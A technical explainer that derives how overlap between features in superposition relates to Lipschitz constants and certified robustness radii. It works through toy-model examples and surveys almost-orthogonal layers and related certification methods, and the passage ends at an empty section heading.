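# Feature Interference and Certified Robustness Bounds in Neural Networks

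## Feature interference, Lipschitz constants and robustness certificates

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. For example, adding a faint pattern to the pixels of a truck photograph can make a network label it as a car. Researchers have found adversarial examples for almost every kind of network they have tried, but still disagree about why these examples exist.

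Researchers in robustness certification treat a network as a mathematical function and try to prove that no change to an input below a given size can alter the output. Interpretability researchers study how the network stores what it has computed about the input. Some of them argue that networks store many properties as overlapping directions, and that this overlap is one reason small changes to the input do so much damage. If they are right, measuring the overlap might help prove that a network is robust, and reducing it might make the proofs stronger.

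### Features, superposition and interference

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. On the usual assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction of its own in that space, and the activations are the sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

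h = Σ a_i w_i

Here w_i is the direction of feature i and a_i is its activation, or how strongly it is present. The evidence for the hypothesis is good but incomplete. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that researchers have located directions for languages, board-game positions and places, and have changed networks' outputs by intervening on those directions. The word "feature" is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions and provisionally chose this one: a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single unit of a layer) to representing. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

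A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with m. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. Sometimes the architecture makes this unavoidable. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B goes from 4,096 numbers to a vocabulary of more than 128,000 word pieces.

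The cost of overlap appears when a later layer reads a feature back. The simplest readout of feature j is the inner product of the activations with w_j, which for directions of length one comes to

w_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (w_j · w_i)

The first term is feature j's own activation. The remaining terms are interference, the effect of other features' activations on the readout of feature j, and their size depends on the inner products between the directions. If the n directions are the columns of a matrix W with m rows, the interference matrix G = W^T W contains all the inner products. Its diagonal entries are 1 for unit-length directions, and its off-diagonal entries measure overlap. The largest off-diagonal entry in absolute value is the mutual coherence, a common one-number summary of overlap.

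For example, three unit feature vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise inner products of −1/2. The readout of feature 1 is then a_1 − (a_2 + a_3)/2, where a_i is the strength of feature i. If only feature 2 is active, with strength 1, the readout of feature 1 is −1/2, even though feature 1 is absent from the input.

### The standard toy model

Most of what researchers know about superposition comes from a very small network that Elhage and colleagues designed so that the true features would be known in advance. Its input x is simply a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers and then tries to restore it:

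h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets, or biases. Since W^T h equals Gx, the interference matrix G is the entire network apart from the biases and the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error between x and x', with more weight on features that count as more important.

The length of w_i is close to one if the network represents feature i and close to zero if the network ignores it. The sum of the squared entries of W is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and dividing it by m gives the number of features per dimension. A value above one means superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes the same measure, although the printed formula divides by n.

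How the network uses its dimensions depends on how sparse the data are. Elhage and colleagues trained it to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. On dense data, it represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

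Sparsity reduces the average error from overlap because a feature interferes with others only while it is active. If there are 100 features and each is active one time in a thousand, then when any feature is active, it is the only one about 95% of the time. The ReLU removes much of the interference in these cases. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, its contribution to the error on feature j is proportional to ReLU(w_j · w_i + b_j)². Negative overlap therefore adds no error when b_j is at or below zero, and a slightly negative bias also removes the error from small positive overlaps. In the example with three directions in a plane, the ReLU changes the false reading of −1/2 to 0, and the network restores the single active feature exactly. When two features are active together at full strength, each reads 1/2 instead of 1, but on sparse data this happens too rarely to add much to the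 average error. The benefit depends on the ReLU, since a purely linear network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

Natural inputs may almost never activate a hundred features at once, but an adversary who controls the input can activate them all slightly. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and that the target has a bias of −0.1. On ordinary data, one of these features at full strength contributes 0.1, which the bias cancels. If the adversary instead raises all 100 by 0.05, each contributes only 0.005, but together they add 0.5, and the bias removes only a fifth of that. The whole change has Euclidean length 0.5, so changing only unrelated features moves the target's readout as far as a change of the same length to the target feature itself.

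Gorton and Lewis write that biases can filter interference only while its total stays bounded, and that an adversary can coordinate activations so that the contributions all push in one direction. They add that the same method can work again at the next layer, on activations the attack has already corrupted. Their claim that the adversary can make the total arbitrarily large holds only if the change to the input may grow too. If the size of that change is limited, the total has an upper bound, which a proof of robustness has to establish.

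Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial vulnerability in their toy model closely tracks the number of features per dimension. It is unclear how much of the vulnerability of ordinary networks has this cause. Other researchers attribute it to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, or to fragile but predictive patterns in the training data. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

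### Lipschitz constants

The standard tool for proving such a ceiling says nothing about features. The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

L = sup ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ / ‖x − x'‖

If the Lipschitz constant L is 3, moving any input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. Distances are Euclidean (l2) unless stated otherwise.

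For a matrix, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, which equals its largest singular value. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3. A network is not a single matrix, but near any given input it behaves almost like one, its Jacobian: the table of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input at that point. The largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere is the Lipschitz constant of the network, provided that the inputs form a convex set. (ReLU has a kink at zero and no derivative there. Generalised gradients take care of that.)

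Finding that maximum exactly is hard, so people usually bound it from above. The method that needs the least compute relies on the fact that the Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants. ReLU has constant 1, so for a plain network of linear layers and ReLUs, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on L. In their review of the field, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) say this bound takes little compute but is typically loose.

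The product bound is loose when the direction one layer stretches most differs from the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

Some networks have no finite Lipschitz constant. Dot-product attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind current language models, grows more sensitive as its inputs get larger, and its sensitivity has no limit if the inputs are unrestricted.

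### From margin to certified radius

A classifier produces a score for each class, F_1(x), F_2(x) and so on, and predicts the class c with the highest score. The margin M(x) is the gap between that score and the next highest. To change the prediction, an adversary must find a change δ to the input that closes the gap.

Take any rival class j. The gap F_c − F_j is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and this vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap can shrink by at most √2 times the distance that the score vector moves. The score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖. So the gap to every rival stays positive as long as

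‖δ‖ < M(x) / (√2 L)

The right-hand side is a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the prediction provably cannot change. If L is known, computing the radius takes one ordinary run of the network, because the margin is calculated directly from the scores.

Suppose the scores are 4.0 for truck, 2.5 for car and lower for everything else, and L is 3. The margin is 1.5 and the certified radius is 1.5 / (1.414 × 3), or about 0.354. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with values between 0 and 1, that allows one value to change by 0.354, or all 3,072 values to change by about 0.006 each, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If the best available upper bound on L were 30, the certified radius would be 0.035, even if the network were no more fragile.

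A large margin alone therefore does not guarantee robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, plots the margin around one test image for two classifiers. For a ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so by the inequality the network's Lipschitz constant must be above 100. The other classifier is built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its margin at the same image is only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but that is enough to certify its prediction to a radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's margin reaches zero.

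The constant L in the formula is global. It holds for every pair of inputs, so one steep spot anywhere raises it for all of them. A local constant covers only a ball around the input and is often much smaller, but the certificate cannot extend beyond that ball. If L_r bounds the constant inside a ball of radius r, the certified radius is the smaller of r and M / (√2 L_r). In the truck example, a local bound of 1.5 within a ball of radius 0.8 would double the certified radius to about 0.71. However, a local bound needs a new calculation for each image, while the global constant needs only one for the whole network. Luo and colleagues describe integer-programming methods that find exact local constants, but only for small networks. They also describe CLEVER, which estimates the constant from gradients at sampled points. Its estimates are tighter but don't provide a certificate, because the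 sample may miss the steepest point.

Randomised smoothing and bound propagation are alternatives to Lipschitz bounds for certifying robustness. Randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote, and uses the vote to compute a certified radius that holds with high probability. Bound propagation starts with the whole set of permitted inputs, computes an outer bound on the values each layer can take in turn, and checks that the predicted class scores highest everywhere inside the final bound.

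### Certificates and failed attacks

Much of the literature instead measures robustness by attacking the network and counting how often its output is still correct. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a small step that raises the network's error, then projects it back into the permitted ball if it has left. Accuracy under such attacks is called empirical robustness. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, often improves it considerably.

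A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. Brau and colleagues describe defences that looked strong until someone attacked them with a better or better-tuned method. When Elhage and colleagues first attacked the toy model by following gradients, they had difficulty on the sparsest data because the ReLUs sat at zero 99% of the time and left almost no gradient to follow. Those results alone would have made the network look robust. The researchers then calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the interference matrix, and these attacks exposed vulnerabilities that the gradient search had missed.

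Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound, and the gap between them can be wide. A network may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but if its margins are small, the certified radii are too small to be of much use.

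A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a confidently wrong prediction can be as stable as a right one. Each certificate covers only a specified kind of change, so a radius in Euclidean distance is little guide to how a model will handle a rotated photograph. Certificates also depend on correct software. A popular method for computing spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in one well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

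### Finding the features of a trained network

Researchers can read the interference matrix G off the weights of the toy model, but in a trained image or language model they must first find the feature directions. The most common method is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network, on the activations of the larger one. The SAE rewrites each activation vector as a combination of directions from a learned dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has dimensions. It is trained to reconstruct the vectors accurately while using only a few directions at a time. To limit the number of directions, some versions penalise the SAE's total activation, and others keep only its k largest activations. If the larger network does add up sparse features, the dictionary should approximate their directions, and the inner products between its entries then estimate G.

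They remain estimates. Gorton and Lewis see no direct way to measure superposition in a real model, so they use the SAE's reconstruction error as a proxy, reasoning that more superposition should make activations harder to reconstruct. Researchers also disagree about whether the SAE's dictionary is the right place to look for features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the blocks between its attention layers) are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs. Neuron axes are perpendicular by definition, so a researcher who treats neurons as a layer's features will find no overlap between their axes, even though the features of an SAE trained on the same layer may overlap a lot. Stevinson and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by studying the last layer of a classifier, where each class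 has its own weight vector and the labels are known. They can therefore compute exact inner products, but only for the classes.

### What a link between the two would have to show

Feature overlap may predict certificates or help to tighten them, since the inner products that carry interference come from the same weights that determine the Lipschitz constant. Experiments have not settled this, because most of those on interference measure attacks, not certificates. Elhage and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis, and Stevinson and colleagues all report how much harm particular attacks did. A finding that attacks grow weaker as overlap falls is encouraging, but it does not establish how large a radius can be proved.

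Reducing overlap between features may reduce a network's capacity, because superposition lets the network represent more features. Elhage and colleagues inferred that robust models should perform worse, since they would have to give up superposition and represent less. If they are right, a penalty on overlap increases robustness but lowers accuracy, and its usefulness depends on how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in robustness.

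Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features would help to show that it will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. A certified radius only rules out a change of output within a small distance of one particular input. To extend that guarantee to deception, someone would have to specify which outputs count as deceptive and which of the inputs a user might type the proof has to cover.

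## Theory: what overlap between features implies for the Lipschitz constant

In the toy model, the feature overlaps and the Lipschitz constant both come from the matrix G, so algebra gives the exact relation between them. The overlaps determine the constant for a single readout of unit-length features, but only limit it to a range for a whole layer, so two layers with equally large overlaps can have quite different constants. The worked numbers and the results marked "derivation" follow from the definitions and do not come from the papers cited.

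### The sensitivity of one readout

The toy model computes h = Wx and reads the features back through W^T. Before the ReLU, readout i is therefore

r_i(x) = Σ_j G_ij x_j + b_i

If an adversary adds δ to the input, the readout changes by Σ_j G_ij δ_j, which is the inner product of δ with row i of G. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most the length of the row times the length of δ, and it reaches that value when δ points along the row. The Lipschitz constant L_i of readout i is therefore exactly the length of row i of G (derivation). For feature directions of length one,

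L_i² = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} G_ij²

The ReLU makes no difference here. It never enlarges a change, and it passes changes through untouched wherever the readout is positive.

Elhage and colleagues nearly derived this formula. They attacked feature i with row i of G, scaled to the permitted length. They also defined the dimensionality of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. For unit directions, this fraction equals 1/L_i² (derivation). A feature at right angles to all the others has dimensionality 1 and L_i = 1. Two features that point in opposite directions share one dimension, so each has dimensionality 1/2 and L_i = 1.41.

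Because L_i depends on the squares of the overlaps, many small overlaps can raise it as much as one large one. A feature that overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each also has L_i = 1.41.

The picture changes if the adversary may shift every feature by up to ε at once, so that the size of an attack is its largest single entry (the l∞ distance). The best attack then moves each x_j by ε in the direction given by the sign of G_ij, and the readout moves by ε times the absolute row sum

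R_i = Σ_j |G_ij|

R_i is the l∞ Lipschitz constant of the readout (derivation). It is 2 for the opposite pair and 11 for the feature with 100 small overlaps, although both have the same Euclidean constant.

### Why the average cannot fall below n/m

No arrangement of the directions avoids overlap once n exceeds m, and a classical argument gives the minimum. The sum of all the L_i² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of G, which equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of G. Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey (2021), in *Reframing Neural Networks*, call this sum the frame potential and bound it from below in two steps. The diagonal of G consists of ones, so the eigenvalues add up to n. W has only m rows, so at most m of the eigenvalues differ from zero. Numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, which here means m eigenvalues of n/m each. The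 frame potential is therefore at least n²/m, and dividing by n gives

(1/n) Σ_i L_i² ≥ n/m

The average squared Lipschitz constant of the readouts is thus at least the number of features per dimension (derivation). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the same bound in terms of overlap, with the squared off-diagonal entries of G summing to at least n(n − m)/m. Equality holds when WW^T = (n/m) I. The directions then form a unit-norm tight frame, which can be pictured as a set spread evenly over the space. In a tight frame, every readout has the same constant, L_i = √(n/m), because G² = (n/m) G (derivation). This gives a reason to expect the correlation that Elhage and colleagues found between adversarial vulnerability and features per dimension.

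In trained networks, the vectors that read features usually differ from the vectors that write them. Shi and colleagues cover this case with a separate readout matrix V, so interference depends on M = V^T W instead of G. The same minimum holds if every readout responds to its own feature with strength one (derivation). The diagonal of M then still adds up to n and its rank is still at most m, so applying the same inequality to its singular values gives an average squared row length of at least n/m.

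Separate readouts do help with reconstruction. For features that are uncorrelated and equally variable, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of a tight frame has an average squared error n/m times smaller than the readout through W^T. The best readout divides every reading by n/m, which shrinks the margins and the Lipschitz constants by the same factor, so the certified radius doesn't change (derivation).

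### A worked example, and what happens to the margin

If 100 features in 20 dimensions are arranged as five sets of 20 perpendicular directions, each set rotated differently, they form a tight frame with n/m = 5, so every readout has L_i = √5, or about 2.24. The typical overlap is modest, with a root mean square of about 0.2, because the squared overlaps add up to 400 across 9,900 off-diagonal entries.

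Suppose a monitor reports feature i as present when its readout is above 0.5, and the readout is currently 1, so the margin is 0.5. Because the monitor compares one readout with a fixed threshold, the factor √2 from the classifier formula drops out, and the certified radius is the margin divided by the readout's Lipschitz constant. Without overlap, which would take 100 dimensions, the radius would be 0.5. With overlap, it is 0.5/2.24, or about 0.22. Using only the Lipschitz constant of the whole map from x to Gx, which is 5 here, gives a radius of 0.1. This certificate is valid, but its radius is less than half the one obtained from the row length.

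The row length does not measure how well a network can tell its features apart. Five identical copies of one set of 20 perpendicular directions also form a tight frame with L_i = 2.24, even though each feature shares its direction with four others. The l∞ constant is 5 for these copies but can be as high as 20.9 when the overlap is spread over many features, so the copies have the better l∞ certificate despite having indistinguishable features.

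The comparison between 0.5 and 0.22 holds the margin fixed, but overlap and bias also change the margin. If another feature with an overlap of −0.2 is fully active, the readout of feature i falls from 1 to 0.8, which reduces the margin to 0.3 and the certified radius to 0.13. A bias of −0.1 does not change L_i, but it reduces the margin to 0.4 and the radius to 0.18. The same bias helps when the feature is absent, because the readout starts at −0.1 instead of 0, so the radius within which the monitor cannot raise a false alarm grows from 0.22 to 0.27.

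Elhage and colleagues found that trained toy models have a slightly negative bias, and that the lengths of the directions change to compensate. The squared lengths have to rise to 1.1 to bring the full-strength reading back to 1. This multiplies all of G by 1.1 and raises L_i to 2.46. The radius is then 0.20 for a feature that is present and 0.24 for one that is absent.

A classifier compares readouts with each other, not with a threshold. Stevinson and colleagues derived the best Euclidean attack on the gap between two classes in a linear network with a bottleneck. In the toy model, this attack points along the difference between the two classes' rows of G, so the Lipschitz constant of the gap is the length of that difference (derivation).

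Two features in opposite directions have an overlap of −1, the most extreme possible, but the certified radius for deciding which is stronger is the same as with perpendicular directions. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readouts are 1 and −1, so the gap is 2, compared with 1 for perpendicular directions. The Lipschitz constant of the gap also doubles, from 1.41 to 2.83, so the radius stays at 0.71. For the monitor with its threshold of 0.5, the overlap cuts the radius from 0.5 to 0.35.

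### Bounds for a whole layer

To certify all the readouts together, or to pass a bound on to the next layer, one needs the spectral norm. G is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its spectral norm is its largest eigenvalue, λ_max. This is the Lipschitz constant of the full round trip from x to Gx. The encoding step W alone has constant √λ_max. For unit directions,

n/m ≤ λ_max ≤ max_i R_i

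The lower bound holds because at most m nonzero eigenvalues sum to n, and the largest is at least their average. For the upper bound, let v be an eigenvector for λ_max, and let v_i be its largest entry in absolute value. Then λ_max |v_i| = |Σ_j G_ij v_j| ≤ R_i |v_i|, and dividing by |v_i| gives λ_max ≤ R_i. This is a special case of the Gershgorin circle theorem, which locates the eigenvalues of a matrix from its row sums.

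Elhage and colleagues saw trained toy models settle into a small number of regular shapes. For unit-length directions, these have the following values (derivation):

| Arrangement | Features per dimension | L_i | λ_max | Row sum R_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron (4 features in 3 dimensions) | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Triangle (3 in 2) | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.5 | 2 |
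| Opposite pair (2 in 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| Pentagon (5 in 2) | 2.5 | 1.58 | 2.5 | 3.24 |

The lower bound is exact for all five because they are all tight frames. The upper bound is exact for perpendicular directions and the opposite pair, but a third too high for the triangle. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, it can be four times the true value.

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) show in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* how to tighten the row-sum bound with little computation. They repeatedly multiply the matrix by its own transpose, take a norm of the result and then take the matching root. They prove that for any norm satisfying ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖, including the largest absolute row sum, every step gives an upper bound on the spectral norm and the bounds converge to it quickly. In the triangle example, the row sum of G gives 2, the square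 root of the row sum of G² gives 1.73, the fourth root for G⁴ gives 1.61 and the eighth root for G⁸ gives 1.55, against a true value of 1.5. Stopping early is safe because it makes the certified radius too small. This is an advantage over power iteration, the more common method, which is unsafe to stop early.

### The almost-orthogonal layer

The row sums can also be used to build a layer whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 from the start. Two established methods guarantee the same bound by dividing the weights by their spectral norm, which takes an iterative calculation, or by forcing the weight matrix to be orthogonal, which usually takes a computationally intensive matrix operation. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, instead divide each column of the weight matrix by the square root of the corresponding row sum. They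 call the result an almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer.

Their theorem applies to any matrix W, whatever the lengths of its columns. Let D be the diagonal matrix with D_ii = 1/√R_i, or D_ii = 0 if column i of W is zero. Then the spectral norm of WD is at most 1.

The proof needs only the fact that 2ab ≤ a² + b². Take any vector v of length one and write u = Dv. Then

‖WDv‖² = Σ_ij G_ij u_i u_j

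≤ Σ_ij |G_ij| |u_i| |u_j|

≤ Σ_ij |G_ij| (u_i² + u_j²)/2

= Σ_i R_i u_i² ≤ Σ_i v_i² = 1

To get the last line, we use the symmetry of G, which makes the u_i² and u_j² halves of the sum equal. The factor R_i then cancels the 1/R_i in u_i².

For three unit vectors at 120 degrees, every absolute row sum of G is 2, so the method divides each vector by 1.41. The largest eigenvalue of G falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the spectral norm of the layer becomes √0.75, or 0.87. The theorem allows a norm of 1, so the layer's norm is about 13% smaller than it needs to be. Ten such layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.24, but multiplying their guaranteed constants gives a bound of 1.

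Delattre and colleagues criticise AOL because it does not bound the spectral norm tightly and so constrains the layers too much. Prach and Lampert see this looseness as useful in training. If the columns are perpendicular, each row sum is a squared column length, the rescaling turns the columns into unit vectors, and the norm is exactly 1. If the columns overlap, the matrix loses output range, which makes it harder to fit the data with a large margin. The optimiser therefore moves towards nearly perpendicular columns, even though the method does not require them.

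That pressure cannot make all the columns perpendicular when a layer takes in more features (n) than it has dimensions (m). With 100 features spread out over 20 dimensions, the row sums can approach 20.9 while λ_max is 5, and AOL's rescaling would leave a spectral norm of about 0.5 (derivation). Dividing the whole matrix by its spectral norm would leave exactly 1. AOL also leaves exactly 1 for opposite pairs, because their row sums equal their largest eigenvalue. AOL therefore reduces the spectral norm much further below 1 for some kinds of superposition than for others.

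The method also works for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. As a matrix, such a layer is very large, but its columns are shifted copies of a few filters. The overlap between two columns depends only on the filters and the shift between them, and it is zero when the shifted filters share no positions. Prach and Lampert can therefore compute the row sums from the filters alone, and the amount of computation does not depend on the size of the image.

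### One condition behind several methods

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, show that AOL belongs to a large family. Let T be a diagonal matrix with positive entries such that T − G has no negative eigenvalues, which mathematicians write as G ⪯ T. Then the layer with weights W T^(−1/2) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because

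‖W T^(−1/2) v‖² = (T^(−1/2) v)^T G (T^(−1/2) v) ≤ (T^(−1/2) v)^T T (T^(−1/2) v) = ‖v‖²

Every T that satisfies the condition gives another way to build such a layer. If all the entries of T equal the squared spectral norm of W, the result is spectral normalisation, which divides W by its spectral norm. Setting T = I and forcing G to equal it gives orthogonal layers. AOL uses the row sums R_i. The same condition also covers a layer with a nonlinearity and a skip connection,

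h(x) = x − 2 W T^(−1) σ(W^T x + b)

which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if σ is a ReLU, a tanh or a sigmoid.

Araujo and colleagues then widen the choice by giving each column a positive weight q_i and using

T_ii = Σ_j |G_ij| q_j / q_i

With equal weights, the method reduces to AOL. With unequal weights, training can determine which columns shrink most. In the triangle example, a tiny q_3 shrinks the third vector almost to nothing, which lets the other two keep a length of 0.82 instead of 0.71 (derivation). The layer in effect loses one feature but represents the other two more strongly.

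The guarantee depends on the exact ratios. In their original code, Araujo and colleagues added 0.000001 to q_i in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Kai Hu and colleagues noticed that the resulting layer no longer had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and Araujo and colleagues published a correction with new results. The added 0.000001 matters most when q_i is tiny, because T_ii then comes out far too small. Hu pointed out that also adding it to q_j keeps the computation numerically stable and the proof valid.

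Araujo and colleagues also prove that the AOL scaling, T_ii = R_i, is the best choice in one sense when T − G must be diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition requires every T_ii to be at least R_i. Of all the T that satisfy it, the AOL choice brings the rescaled matrix closest to having perpendicular unit columns, as measured by the square root of the sum of the squared entries of T^(−1/2) G T^(−1/2) − I.

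The theorem is true, but the printed proof has a gap. It assumes that each squared entry of that difference shrinks when T_ii shrinks, but the off-diagonal entries grow. The sum of the squared entries, which is the squared distance, still shrinks because its derivative with respect to 1/T_ii is 2[(G T^(−1) G)_ii − G_ii], which is never positive as long as G ⪯ T (derivation).

Diagonal dominance is stronger than the Lipschitz bound requires. For the triangle, AOL sets T = 2I, but T = 1.5I also satisfies G ⪯ T. This choice shrinks the vectors less, leaves a spectral norm of exactly 1 and gets closer to orthogonality, at a distance of 1.00 instead of 1.06 (derivation). Finding the best T in general is a convex optimisation problem. Araujo and colleagues say it is solvable on toy examples but not practical for large networks.

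### Where overlap is a poor predictor

AOL uses only absolute values, so like any measure that ignores signs, it cannot distinguish positive overlaps from negative ones, even when they give different values of λ_max. Consider four unit vectors in which every pair has an inner product of +1/3, and another four in which every pair has an inner product of −1/3. The negative set forms a regular tetrahedron and fits into three dimensions, while the positive set needs four. Both sets have a mutual coherence of 1/3, a row length L_i of 1.15 and an absolute row sum of 2, but λ_max is 2 for the positive set and 4/3 for the negative one. When an adversary raises all four features together, their contributions add up if the overlaps are positive and cancel if they are negative.

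A larger eigenvalue also does not always mean less robustness. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the biases are zero, and the network predicts the feature with the highest readout. With positive overlaps, the margin is 2/3 and the Lipschitz constant of the gap to each rival is 0.94. With negative overlaps, the margin is 4/3 and the constant is 1.89. The exact certified radius is 0.71 in both cases, the same as with no overlap (derivation). A certificate computed from the margin and λ_max gives 0.71 for the negative overlaps but only 0.24 for the positive ones, so the positive overlaps reduce the radius that this standard formula certifies without reducing the true robustness on this input.

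A layer's Lipschitz constant depends on the lengths of its weight matrix's columns as well as the angles between them. The matrix W = 10I has perpendicular columns and a mutual coherence of zero, but it multiplies every distance by 10. A layer could therefore satisfy a training penalty on the angles between features and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. Any such penalty needs a separate limit on column lengths.

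It is also easy to measure the wrong matrix. A rotation of the plane by 45 degrees has the matrix

( 0.71  −0.71 )

( 0.71   0.71 )

Shi and colleagues use a rotation W to distinguish polysemanticity from interference, which people often confuse. The off-diagonal entries of W are as large as its diagonal ones, so each neuron responds to both features and is polysemantic. But the columns of W are perpendicular unit vectors, so G = I and the features do not interfere. The rotation also leaves all distances unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Large off-diagonal entries in W therefore show only that the features are not aligned with the neurons, and overlap between features has to be read from the off-diagonal entries of G.

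### Off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian

Some researchers look for interference in a network's Jacobian instead of its weights. In the toy model, row i of the Jacobian equals row i of G when readout i is positive, and the ReLU makes the row zero otherwise. The off-diagonal entries in the rows of positive readouts are therefore the overlaps in G (derivation). If only readout i is positive, the spectral norm of the Jacobian is L_i. With more positive readouts, the norm can rise to at most λ_max. In the example with 100 features, it is 2.24 for one positive readout and at most 5 for any number of them.

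This agreement depends on the coordinates. The inputs and outputs of the toy model are the features themselves, so an off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian is the effect of one feature on the readout of another. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels and the outputs are class scores or neurons. Rotating the input or output coordinates changes the entries of the Jacobian but not its spectral norm. The singular value decomposition even gives a pair of coordinate systems for any matrix in which all its off-diagonal entries are zero. A sum of off-diagonal entries is therefore informative about interference only if the coordinates have been shown to be features, while the spectral norm is relevant to robustness in any rotated coordinates.

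Even when the feature directions are known, the attacker of a trained network controls the pixels and not the features. If the activations of a layer are h = Σ_j a_j w_j, the gradient of readout i with respect to the pixels is

Σ_j G_ij ∇a_j

where ∇a_j is the gradient of feature j's activation (derivation). The sensitivity of the readout depends on the overlaps and on how the gradients of the different features line up. Suppose that feature i overlaps with four others by 0.2 each, and that every feature gradient has length 1. If the gradients are perpendicular, as in the toy model, the sensitivity is 1.08. If all five are identical it is 1.8, and if the other four point the opposite way from feature i's own gradient it is only 0.2. The same row of G is compatible with a ninefold range of sensitivities, so overlap measured inside a trained network cannot by itself predict how the network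 responds to changes in its input.

A Jacobian also describes the network at only one input. In the triangle example with a bias of −0.1, all three readouts are closed at x = 0, so the Jacobian there is zero, even though a change of just over 0.08 in the right direction opens one of them. A certificate based on Jacobians therefore has to bound their spectral norm at every point of the ball it covers.

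The toy model's local Lipschitz constant can be computed by hand. With zero biases and input x = (1, 0, 0), the triangle's readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Only the first ReLU is active, and the Jacobian has spectral norm 1.22. The other two readouts are each 0.5 below zero and have a Lipschitz constant of 1.22, so neither of their ReLUs can become active within a distance of 0.41. The Jacobian is therefore constant inside that ball, and 1.22 is a valid local Lipschitz constant there. Outside the ball, a second ReLU may become active, in which case the spectral norm rises to 1.5 (derivation).

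The same reasoning applies to a deep ReLU network, but each ReLU that could switch on or off somewhere in the ball doubles the number of patterns to consider. Prach and Lampert note that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. An upper bound has to cover all the patterns at once, and its looseness depends on much more than the overlap between features.

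## Theory: certificates computed from dictionary overlap

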